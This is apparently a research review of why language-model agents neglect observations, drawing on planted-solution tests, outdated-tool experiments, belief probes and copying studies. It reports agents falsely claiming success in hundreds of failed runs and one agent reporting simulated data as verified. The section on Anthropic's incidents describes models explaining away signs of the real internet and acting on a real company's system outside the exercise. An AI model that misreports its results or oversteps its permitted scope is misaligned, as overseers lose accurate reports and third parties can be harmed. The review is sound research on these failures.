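On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a discovered solution more often as reasoning effort increased, from 17.65% of the time at low effort to 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On SWE-Bench Verified, its overall rate of use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. In AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

Prompts have a smaller effect. Agents used solution.sh in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs with a basic prompt and in 37% with one that ordered them to investigate every file they discovered. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from this stricter prompt, so an agent that left solution.sh unopened was also disobeying an instruction. Timing had a larger effect than stricter wording. Use rose to 53% when Engländer and colleagues inserted a message at the moment of discovery, asking the agent whether anything it had observed could be relevant.

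Giving the agent a file-editing tool as well as the command line made it less likely to use solutions it discovered. The share of discovered solutions that gpt-oss-120b used fell from 18% to 9% with the SWE-agent harness and from 18% to 11% with another harness, Terminus. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on learned habits when they have a familiar tool. But the editor also raised the model's success rate on the unmodified benchmark, from 5.8% to 50.8% in SWE-agent. This does not fit well with their claim that the settings that maximise curiosity also give the best performance. The claim holds for the prompts they tried, but an agent with a working editor may have less need for a ready-made solution.

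They also fine-tuned Command A on two sets of recorded runs, one covering a broad range of terminal tasks and the other only AppWorld tasks. The AppWorld-trained model solved more AppWorld tasks in a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained model solved more tasks (69% against about 66%), which suggests that narrow training left the AppWorld-trained model with fewer approaches to try.

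On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld-trained model also used the solution less (in 41% of runs against 50%), but it discovered the solution less often too. Both models used the solution about 63% of the time once they had found it, so narrow training reduced exploration there without changing how often the models used what they found. Specialised training does not always lower use. A third version of Command A, trained on software repairs, used more of the solutions in SWE-Bench Verified than the terminal-trained version did (21% against 15%).

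Engländer and colleagues tried to correct the deficit through training in three ways. They selected runs with curious opening moves, removed and restored files midway through a run, and inserted bad turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these methods increased the agent's use of what it observed.

### Could the agents be declining to cheat?

An agent that finds a file called solution.sh may have a decent reason to leave it alone. The user asked it to solve a problem, and copying an existing answer could look like cheating. If the agents left the file alone for this reason, they considered the observation and decided not to use it, which is not neglect.

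Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents leave discovered solutions unused because they suspect a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to sort the unused discoveries into five categories, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case of suspicion in any benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, at least 97% of these agents never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention it in 50% of cases and mentioned it without planning to investigate in another 45%.

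None of the five categories was specifically for remarks that "this would be cheating". Such remarks would probably have been counted as a stated preference for the agent's own approach, a category that never exceeded 5%. So agents rarely wrote down this concern, at least within three turns, though they may still have acted on it, since models don't always write out their reasons.

The file names provide better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the planted file about as often when it was called README.md (37.5%) as when it was called solution.sh (37.1%). An agent can't know that a README contains the answer until it reads it, so honesty can't be why it leaves the file closed. The rates could match because a README gives an agent less reason to worry about cheating and less reason to look, and the two effects cancel out. But the similar rates, together with the instruction to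 investigate every file, make honesty an unlikely explanation for most of the Terminal-Bench result.

In AppWorld, however, the design can't exclude a silent refusal. AppWorld has the lowest rates of use, its prompt doesn't tell the agent to investigate everything, and its help text states that the command gives away the answer. A prompt that permitted the agent to use anything it found would do much to settle the question, but Engländer and colleagues didn't test one. In their nearest condition, on Terminal-Bench, they told the agent to look for the solution file and execute it. Use rose to 95%, which shows that the agent could follow the file, but the instruction left nothing for it to notice by itself.

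### Outdated procedures

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), where cheating isn't an issue, had agents complete a task with a small simulated calendar, to-do list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without notice and set a similar task. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changes from "attendees" to "guests". If an agent uses the old field, the service replies that it has accepted the request but stores an event with no participants.

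The six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, did far worse with outdated experience than with none. When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning (for example, that priority runs from 1 to 4), agents succeeded 63% of the time with no earlier task, 100% after an earlier task on the same version, and 23% after one on the other version. With complete documentation, agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% even when the tool definition in their input listed the new field. They reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

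Most of this is outdated memory rather than observational neglect. The reply to the faulty request shows no fault, and the tool definition is part of the input, not a reply to an action. One version of the experiment does test neglect. Xu and colleagues made the service return the stored object after every write, so the agent received, for example, an event with an empty participant list. Success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the wrong state and did not write again. A 79% success rate with 77 failures implies about 370 runs, so roughly 16% of all runs ended in neglect in the strict sense.

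Agents that looked up the stored state on their own initiative did much better. Of 97 runs in which an agent used the old procedure and then checked the result, 94 ended with the error corrected. This fits Engländer and colleagues' view that agents use what they set out to find and overlook what they didn't ask for. But the agents that chose to check may also be more careful, so checking may not explain all of the difference. Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every write, while three of the other models never checked when the documentation was complete.

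The effect of a warning depended heavily on where it appeared in the input. An instruction to read the documentation before writing raised success to 99% when it was in the task message, but lowered success from 46% to 29% when it was in the system prompt, which opens the model's input. Agents given the instruction in the system prompt followed it in the earlier task but hardly ever in the later one. An instruction to check the stored result raised success to 91%, but took more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience needs.

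Xu and colleagues also replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. When this invented history included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% after their own earlier task. Agents may therefore look more attentive than they are on their own in any test that supplies a competent history, as Chen and Chen's edited situations do.

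### Discounted evidence in Anthropic's incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that misjudged their surroundings over hundreds of steps while working on security exercises. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet, such as real domains and a registration page with bot protection. It wrote that the protection "smells like the REAL internet" and, one step later, that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real system. The instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model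 had identified about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

An internal research model showed a smaller gap. It spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real, and in its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from that stretch as pointing to a real system. A separate instance, shown the same evidence piece by piece, treated 66% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation.

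Some of the gap is legitimate, because the instances that judged isolated outputs lacked the context of the run, including the statement that there was no internet access. They also had to answer a direct question that Mythos 5 was free to skip. But a model with the run's context should still have revised its conclusion as the evidence accumulated.

The resemblance to ALFWorld is that a model could read the evidence correctly on its own and failed to use it in the middle of a task. The 27% of outputs that Mythos 5 passed over in silence come closest to the knife on the table. The 72% are different, because there the model did take the output into account and explained it away. In terms of the belief update, the odds after an observation $o$ are

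$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid o)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{real})}{P(o \mid \text{simulated})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}.$$

If "simulated" means a perfect replica of the internet, it predicts every observation as well as "real" does. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and no amount of evidence changes the belief. The research model did settle on a sealed replica, and its mistake was giving such a far-fetched hypothesis so much weight to begin with. Neglect in ALFWorld can't be explained this way, because no hypothesis makes a knife listed on the table consistent with the need to go and find one.

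The models could also benefit from the error, because a model that decided the internet was simulated could carry on with the exercise, whereas an agent that ignores the knife makes its own task harder. When Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, the model did so in every replay that started from where the exercise had broken down.

In other replays from one decision point, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the planned action every time. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that it had reached a real company's system but assumed without checking that the exercise covered it.

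As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, recent text had the most influence. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems the exercise covered came last in the input, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These percentages describe a few long runs that Anthropic examined because they went wrong, so they don't measure how common such reasoning is. In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic identified three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. It also took the models' statements about a simulation as a sign of what they believed, but has since written that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

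Anthropic found no single root cause. On a later test that scores biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries, including tasks where the right response was to accept failure, scored 2.8.

### Measurements on current frontier models

No published study appears to have repeated solution injection on models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, or to have measured how often they neglect observations in ordinary coding work. A repeat would be harder to interpret than the original because developers now train models not to exploit flaws in their tasks. A frontier model that did not use a planted answer might well be following that training rather than neglecting the answer.

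*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest figure for terminal work. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on four benchmarks. The model made helpful use of feedback in 76 to 82% of the episodes where usable feedback was available, though the same model also did the judging. The remaining 18 to 24% is at best a loose upper bound on neglect, since an agent can also read feedback and respond badly.

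*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as coding agents on chains of 20 requests to change the same code. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, but this isn't evidence of neglect, because nobody told them when a request had failed. When agents received one message after each failure and one chance to repair it, completion rose to 59%. They repaired only a tenth to a third of their mistakes when told just that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test. They tried to respond to the messages but often couldn't find the fault.

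*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models read what they retrieve. It changed details in patient records and had six frontier models retrieve the records with a tool. All six looked up similar information. Five scored higher with the tool than without it, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, while the best model reached 0.273. According to the study, GPT-5.4 didn't improve because it failed to respond to the information, although it had obtained it.

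The most direct evidence on current models comes from simulated robots. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on searching kitchens, inspecting objects and working out how mechanisms function. In 15 to 22% of failures, an object the task required had been in view, but the agent never acted on it. These agents receive camera images, so they may not have recognised the object. *LEAF* (2026), another study of robot agents, found that agents that accidentally undo a finished step rarely restore it. They seldom recheck a subgoal once they have marked it complete in their plan.

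One of Liu and colleagues' tasks better isolates how agents respond to failed actions. The agent has to open a box by sliding bolts that block one another. When a cover hides how the bolts interlock, the agent can learn the order only by trying a bolt and observing what moves. The cover reduced Opus 5.5's success rate from 94% to 37%, and in 12 of its 26 failed attempts, Opus pulled the same kind of blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94% of the time without the cover and 96% with it.

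## First explanation: the new observation does not change the agent's belief

An agent that pulls the same blocked bolt three times behaves as if it still expected the bolt to move. Wang and colleagues attribute observational neglect in general to belief inertia, in which the agent forms an expectation of what its action will do and keeps that expectation even after an observation contradicts it. The agent then bases its next thought and command on a belief that was already wrong when it began to write them.

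Since a transcript contains no separate record of the belief, the case for this explanation depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it.

### Reading a belief from a yes-no question

Their probe is a question about a single fact. They take the history $h_t$ up to the step of interest, append a yes-no question $q_v$ about some variable $v$ (for example, "Is the key currently in the box?"), and give the result to the same model that is playing the game. They then read the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The two that matter are the logits for "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer:

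$$s(h_t, q_v) = \ell_{\text{yes}}(h_t, q_v) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h_t, q_v).$$

A model may lean towards "no" on a particular question whatever has happened in the game. To remove this bias, Wang and colleagues ask the same question with an empty history $h_\emptyset$ and subtract the result:

$$\beta(h_t, q_v) = s(h_t, q_v) - s(h_\emptyset, q_v).$$

Finally, they multiply $\beta$ by $y_v$, which is $+1$ if the true answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no. The result, $A = y_v\,\beta$, is positive if the belief agrees with the true state and negative if it doesn't. They treat the size of $A$ as a measure of confidence.

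Here is an example with invented logits. The agent has just arrived at table 1, the observation lists a knife there, and the question is whether there is a knife on table 1. With the history in the input, "yes" gets 11.9 and "no" gets 12.4, so $s = -0.5$. With no history, "yes" gets 10.1 and "no" gets 10.3, so the bias is $-0.2$. The corrected value is $-0.5 - (-0.2) = -0.3$. The true answer is yes, so $A = -0.3$ and the probe records a false belief. If there had been no knife on the table, the same logits would have given $A = +0.3$, a true belief.

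The correction can make the probe record a false belief when the model would answer correctly. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the model leans towards "yes" by 0.5 with no history and by 0.2 with it. The corrected value is again $-0.3$, which counts as a false belief, even though the model would still answer "yes". The sign of $A$ therefore indicates which way the history has pushed the answer, not necessarily which answer the agent would give.

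### Three readings around one action

Wang and colleagues applied the probe to their 100 ALFWorld neglect cases, which came from agents trained with SFT and with RL. For each case, they took the fact that the observation revealed and probed the agent's belief about it at three points.

| Point of the reading | What the input ends with | Result, for SFT and RL agents alike |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The previous observation | Close to zero |
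| After the action, before its result | The new command | Clearly negative |
| After the observation | The new observation | Slightly higher, still negative |

So the agent starts with no particular belief, forms a wrong one as soon as it acts, and mostly keeps it when the observation arrives. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent's next step follows from the belief it formed right after acting.

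A wrong belief before the observation isn't a fault in itself. An agent that has just decided to go to table 1 can't know what is on it. Even an ideal agent would lean towards "no" if the knife could be in any of several places, but it would change its mind after reading the list.

The change in belief when the agent issues the command is harder to explain. Walking to a table doesn't move the knife, so it shouldn't make the knife any less likely to be there. A change makes more sense if the command was to take something. After "take knife 1", the agent reasonably expects to be holding the knife, and "Nothing happens." then shows that it isn't. Belief inertia describes this kind of case well, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 cases involved manipulations and how many involved searches like the one in their example.

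The drop could also come from the format of the probe. The input for the middle reading stops after a command, where the game normally supplies the next text. A question inserted there may shift the logits for "yes" and "no" regardless of what the agent believes. The obvious check is to take the same readings at steps where the agent did use the observation. If the belief drops just as far after those commands, the drop has little to do with neglect. Wang and colleagues report readings only for the neglect cases.

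The readings are also small. Wang and colleagues describe the wrong belief after the action as strong, but the scale of their chart runs only from about $-0.4$ to $0.1$. If these are plain logits, as the formula implies, a shift of $-0.4$ turns even odds into roughly 40 to 60. An average of that size could mean that all the agents are slightly wrong, or that some are firmly wrong and others are right. A slight preference can still decide what an agent writes, because Wang and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0, so the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. But they also say that agents hold on to these beliefs "stubbornly", which is a strong word for a 40 to 60 preference.

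### What the selection of cases guarantees

The most important result is that the agent's belief stays wrong after the observation, but Wang and colleagues chose and measured their cases in a way that almost guarantees this result.

To validate the probe, the researchers compared its answers with what the agent wrote next in 100 sampled cases. The probe gave "no" in 96% of the cases where the agent's next thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92% of the cases where it implied "yes". They take this as evidence that the probe measures what the agent believes.

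But they selected the neglect cases because the next thought was wrong about the observation. If the thought is that the agent still needs to find a knife, and the probe matches the thought more than nine times in ten, the probe will almost always record a false belief. The experiment then adds little to what was already in the transcript.

Treating the validation and neglect cases as different samples, so that agreement in one needn't carry over to the other, would avoid this problem but weaken the validation. At most steps, an agent reads its observation correctly, so its thought and its answer to the probe would agree because both are right. The validation figures allow four to eight disagreements in 100 cases. If only four of the 100 were neglect cases, the probe could have contradicted the thought in all four and still achieved the reported agreement.

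A probe can also miss an update inside the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated in words with beliefs read from their internal states, as the models played games against opponents whose strategy they had to infer. It measured how closely each change in belief correlated with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed the ideal updates substantially better than the stated beliefs did. Wang and colleagues' probe reads the logits of an answer to a question, so what it measures is closer to a stated belief. An agent could fail their probe even if some internal representation of the knife's location was correct.

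The probe results give some support to belief inertia, because the probe is a direct question about the fact that the agent ignored. If the agent had merely skipped over the knife in a list of objects, a question about a knife should have drawn its attention there and improved its answer. The reading rose only slightly after the observation and stayed negative, which is some evidence against a simple lapse of attention. This evidence would be stronger if we knew that these agents could answer such questions at all. They are small models, and SFT had taught them to produce thoughts and commands, not to answer questions about the room. A question about an object the agent had no reason to neglect, such as a plate on the same table, would have shown whether they could.

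Researchers could run a stronger test by probing the agent's belief at every step of ordinary games, after the agent issues a command but before it sees the result, instead of selecting cases by what the agent wrote. If belief inertia causes neglect, the agent should ignore observations more often when its expectation was confident and wrong, and rarely when it expected nothing in particular.

### Telling the agent the true state

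To test whether the wrong belief causes the neglect, Wang and colleagues tried to correct the belief. In the same cases, they added a description of the environment's true state to the history, after the observation. When they probed the belief again, the readings were positive for both the SFT and RL agents. The agents' task success rates also rose markedly. Wang and colleagues infer that failure to update the belief is the main bottleneck, and that the agents can reason and act correctly once they have the right belief.

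The second half of this inference is well supported. If the agents had been unable to use a knife they knew about, the description wouldn't have helped. This half also agrees with Anthropic's replays, in which an outright statement about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 more reliably than a collection of signs did.

The first half is less secure because the description may do more than correct the belief. It can contain facts that were not in the observation, such as what the agent is holding or where other objects are, and these would raise the success rate even for an agent that had read the observation perfectly. It also repeats the crucial fact at the end of the input, where text tends to have more influence. Either effect might change the next command even if the agent's belief was not stale.

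The added text affects both the probe result and the success rate, so their improving together also does not show that the model acts on the belief the probe measures. A model that has just received the sentence "there is a knife on table 1" will tend to answer "yes" when asked whether there is a knife on table 1, and will tend to take the knife, whether or not the action depends on that belief. To test whether it does, one would have to change the belief without adding text, for example by editing the model's activations, and check whether the action changed too. A simpler control would append a second copy of the observation in place of the state description. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from repetition or position, and additional facts would be unnecessary.

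The test also complicates the idea of inertia, because it shows that the belief isn't resistant to evidence in general. The observation listed the knife but barely changed the belief. One line later, the state description reported the same fact in different words and reversed the belief. Either the form or position of the observation must make it less effective, or the extra facts in the description must matter.

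Neglect also reduced these agents' success less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues plot the success rates on a scale from 40% to 80%, so even without the description, the agents still completed at least about 40% of the tasks in which they had ignored an observation. The description could have added at most about 40 percentage points.

### Cutting the history to two turns

When Wang and colleagues kept only the last two turns of the history, neglect persisted in 95% of the failure cases. If the agent had overlooked the knife because its input was crowded, the shorter history would have fixed the problem more often.

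This is the cleanest result in the paper. For these cases, it rules out the explanation that the agent failed to find the observation in a long record, and it makes a long accumulation of old text an unlikely cause. Its main weakness is the lack of a comparison with steps where the agent had used the observation correctly. A model trained on full histories may behave oddly when most of the history is missing, so some of the 95% could be new failures caused by the cut. But the cut would also have to fix the original failure in those same cases, which seems unlikely to have happened in more than a few.

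The control narrows the belief-inertia account as well. If the agent ignores the knife with only two turns in its input, its wrong belief can't depend on a conviction built up over twenty steps of fruitless searching. The belief must come from those two turns, the task description, or habits the model learned in training. The two turns still include something the agent recently wrote, perhaps that it needs to find a knife, and the agent may be continuing that text. An agent that had learned to search drawers regardless of what it reads would also ignore the knife in this test. The 95% result is compatible with all of these causes.

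Long interactions may still make updating worse in other settings. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the models' stated and internal beliefs both drifted away from the ideal updates as the games went on. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in simple matrix games, and by the third turn in a version of poker and in The Chameleon, a bluffing game. Those models had to combine many weak clues about an opponent, whereas the ALFWorld agent has to read one conclusive sentence.

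### Resistance to feedback in question answering

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had found a similar failure outside agent environments a year earlier. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, a model answered a question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. In the strongest version, the feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, where the benchmark supplied one, a worked solution. GPT-4.1 mini had to point out the error without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if the feedback included it anyway. The answering model's input contained all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

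They tested three Llama models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the level a model would have reached by absorbing all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the questions that Claude still got wrong. Depending on the benchmark and the version of Claude, it attributed 63 to 100% of them to resistance to good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

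"Resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these failures. A model that can't solve a competition problem after ten hints may have taken in every hint and still lack the ability. Multiple-choice questions are more revealing because a model can solve them by elimination. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has four options per question, so a model that knew no science could still be right by its fourth attempt if it avoided options it had already tried. When told only that its answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% after ten rounds, leaving roughly one question in seven unsolved. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often returned to the same one or two options. Unless formatting errors account for much of the shortfall, this is close to observational neglect, since the model has just read that an answer is wrong and gives it again.

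Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 25 answers and discarded those that had already failed. This improved accuracy more than only making the outputs more random, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

They also looked for causes, and ruled out several:

- **Familiarity with the subject.** Llama 3.3 was no more or less receptive to corrections about entities with many Wikipedia page views than about obscure ones.
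- **Length of the reasoning.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it began with lower accuracy on the longer problems.
- **Particular stubborn questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Between them they left 29 GPQA questions unsolved, but only two of these defeated all three.

Their finding on overconfidence changed between versions. In June 2025, they ruled it out, because the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer was a poor predictor of how much it would improve. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 reversed this, using a different measure. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by their meaning and calculates

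$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of each group. If all 50 samples give the same answer, $H = 0$. If they split evenly between two answers, $H = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. At low entropy, models corrected almost none of their errors, while at higher entropy they corrected 40 to 80% of them.

This fits belief inertia, in which a model with a firm answer keeps it. However, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers with the feedback already in the input. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after a correction has zero entropy, but it has also, by definition, resisted the correction. So entropy partly measures the failure it is supposed to predict, much as Wang and colleagues' probe does. Measuring entropy before the feedback would avoid this problem.

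They also asked the models directly about the feedback. In more than 95% of the answers the models claimed to understand it, and in more than 96% they claimed to update accordingly, but the same models kept making the errors. For example, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner, which is 1/2. It first assumed that these points form a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. After the feedback, it acknowledged that the boundaries are generally oblique lines, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. A model's statement that it has updated its belief is therefore poor evidence that it has. Wang and colleagues' probe provides better evidence because its questions are about the environment and it corrects for a general tendency to say yes.

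### Newer evidence

All the models in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a replication with the leading models of late 2026. The belief-inertia experiments are more recent, but their agents are small. Wang and colleagues probed only trained agents, so they have no probe results for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2.

Two later works found the same kind of failure by other methods. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that when a clarification in a dialogue invalidates a model's first interpretation, the model can acknowledge the clarification and still give an answer shaped by the old interpretation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found 68 in which evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action had appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in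 only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The figure of 7 out of 68 understates how often agents respond to such evidence, because runs in which they respond well are less likely to fail and enter the sample. In 32 of the runs, the evidence was also already present when the error first occurred, so it wasn't necessarily in the latest observation. But the agents' behavior after something went wrong supports Wang and colleagues' account better than the researchers' own probe does. Agents responded in 34 of the failed runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the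 loop came back in another form.

The 19 cases in which the agent acknowledged the evidence fit this explanation less well. Either the acknowledgement was as empty as the assurances in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, or the agent registered the evidence but failed to act on it.

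## Second explanation: the agent copies its own earlier words

Language models tend to repeat phrases already in their input, and an agent's input includes its own earlier thoughts and commands. An agent that has just written that it needs to find a knife may write the same thing again for that reason alone, even if the environment's reply listed a knife. On this account, neglect occurs because the agent's own words influence its next step more than the environment's do. The agent need not have a false belief about the kitchen.

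### How copying works

Language models process text with attention heads, which give each earlier position a weight and gather information from it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described an important type called the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the input contains "look at cd 2" and the model has just produced "look at", induction heads make "cd 2" more likely. This usually helps the model, which can pick up the format of worked examples and spell "countertop 2" the way the game does. But the mechanism works the same way whether or not the earlier command succeeded.

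In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents imitate their own past replies as if these were worked examples. They found a diagonal pattern in the attention of models with about 8 billion parameters. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attends strongly to tokens around the tenth position of earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's own replies rose, while the share on the environment's text stayed about the same.

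The success rates Wan and colleagues report fit this account less well. Giving Qwen3-8B the full history instead of the last six exchanges lowered its score from 74 to 39 in a maze game and from 68.2 to 61.0 in ALFWorld, but GPT-4o-mini did better in ALFWorld with the full history (62.0 against 52.5). Wan and colleagues also trained the models to prefer the action they would have chosen with a shorter history. This reduced Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention by about 11% and raised its average score over eight environments, but its ALFWorld score with the full history fell from 61.0 to 59.5. Diagonal attention may well accompany imitation, but reducing it did not reliably help in ALFWorld, where most of the evidence on neglect comes from.

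### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured copying more directly. When a command fails, most harnesses add the command and its error message to the model's input, on the assumption that the model will then avoid that command. Gumaan tested whether the failed command becomes less likely.

Let $C$ be the input before the attempt, $a$ the command that fails, and $C \oplus (a, o)$ the input after the harness has appended the command and a reply $o$. The corrective gain is

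$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})).$$

Both terms give the log-probability of the same string. $G$ is positive if the record of the failure has made the command less likely, as intended, and negative if it has made the agent more likely to repeat the command. $G$ is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by $e \approx 2.72$.

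Appending a failed command changes the input in two ways, since it adds the wording of the command and also the information that it failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan paired the same command with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", which doesn't say whether it worked. The copying term is the change from adding the command with this neutral reply:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})) - \log \pi(a \mid C).$$

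The meaning term is the further change from replacing the neutral reply with the error message:

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})).$$

When we add the two, the neutral case cancels and leaves

$$-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}.$$

If a model copied nothing and took the error into account, the first term would be near zero and the second would be clearly negative. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two terms averaged 9.91 and 4.00 nats, so its corrective gain was $-13.91$.

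### What the six models did

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. The failing commands were correct ones with a small error added. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which the tool rejects because it has no `contact_name` argument.

The gain was negative for all six models, and for each model it was negative in at least 90% of individual cases. It averaged $-17.38$ nats per command, or about $-1.03$ per token, so each token of the failed command became about 2.8 times as likely on average ($e^{1.03}$). The copying term accounted for 83% of the total. In a second environment, where three of the models had to repair short Python programs, the gain per token was about the same.

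A total of 17 nats corresponds to a factor of about 35 million, which overstates the change because the exact string was extremely improbable to begin with. A more useful measure is the failed command's share of the combined probability of four candidates: the failed command, the correct one and two other wrong ones. That share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, the models reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, up from none. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated the command in 3% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

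Copying also made the correct command more likely, since it shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the correct command's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats, about 13 nats less than the failed command's. As a further control, Gumaan recorded a different wrong command as the failed one. This reduced the effect by 13.7 nats, so most of it depended on the particular string in the input and not on the presence of a failure.

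Shortening the error message to the name of the error had no clear effect, and neither did adding a hint about the correct argument. But including the failed command in the message, as Python's error reports often do, made the agent 0.71 nats more likely to repeat it. A second identical failure added 3.33 nats to the effect of the first. One copy of a command was therefore enough to produce most of the effect, which fits the finding that neglect persists when only two turns of history remain.

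The meaning term is harder to interpret than the copying term. It was slightly positive for the office tools, so the models were slightly more likely to repeat the failed command after the error message than after the neutral reply. Gumaan suggests that this happens because the message names the tool and argument again. The choice of neutral reply may also contribute. After "Call recorded.", a sensible agent moves on to the next step. After an error, it still has to look up the contact, and the correct command looks almost the same as the failed one. A model that understood the error could therefore give more probability to all similar commands, including the failed one. Gumaan's comparison with a reply reporting success has the same problem, since repeating a command that has worked is usually a mistake too. The small meaning term is therefore weak evidence that the models fail to understand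 errors. In the program-repair environment, the term was slightly negative, which suggests that the models do take some notice of errors.

### Changing the record of a failure

If the wording of the failed command causes the problem, a harness can help by leaving it out of the input. Gumaan replaced the failed command with a short description of what went wrong, such as a note that an attempt with `find_contact` failed because an argument name was invalid. This removed 76% of the effect. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well on the two models tested with both, so the benefit came from leaving out the command rather than from the quality of the description.

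A "do not repeat" instruction changed the probability of repetition by only 0.07 nats, in the wrong direction and within the margin of error.

Gumaan then had Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks by itself, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. In these runs, the harness also banned the model from repeating failed commands. Whenever the model was about to complete a command that had already failed, the harness set the probability of the last token to zero. It did not block the first token, because a corrected command often starts the same way as the failed one.

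| Record of the failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failed one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and error message (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard, with "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description without the command | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard, with ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
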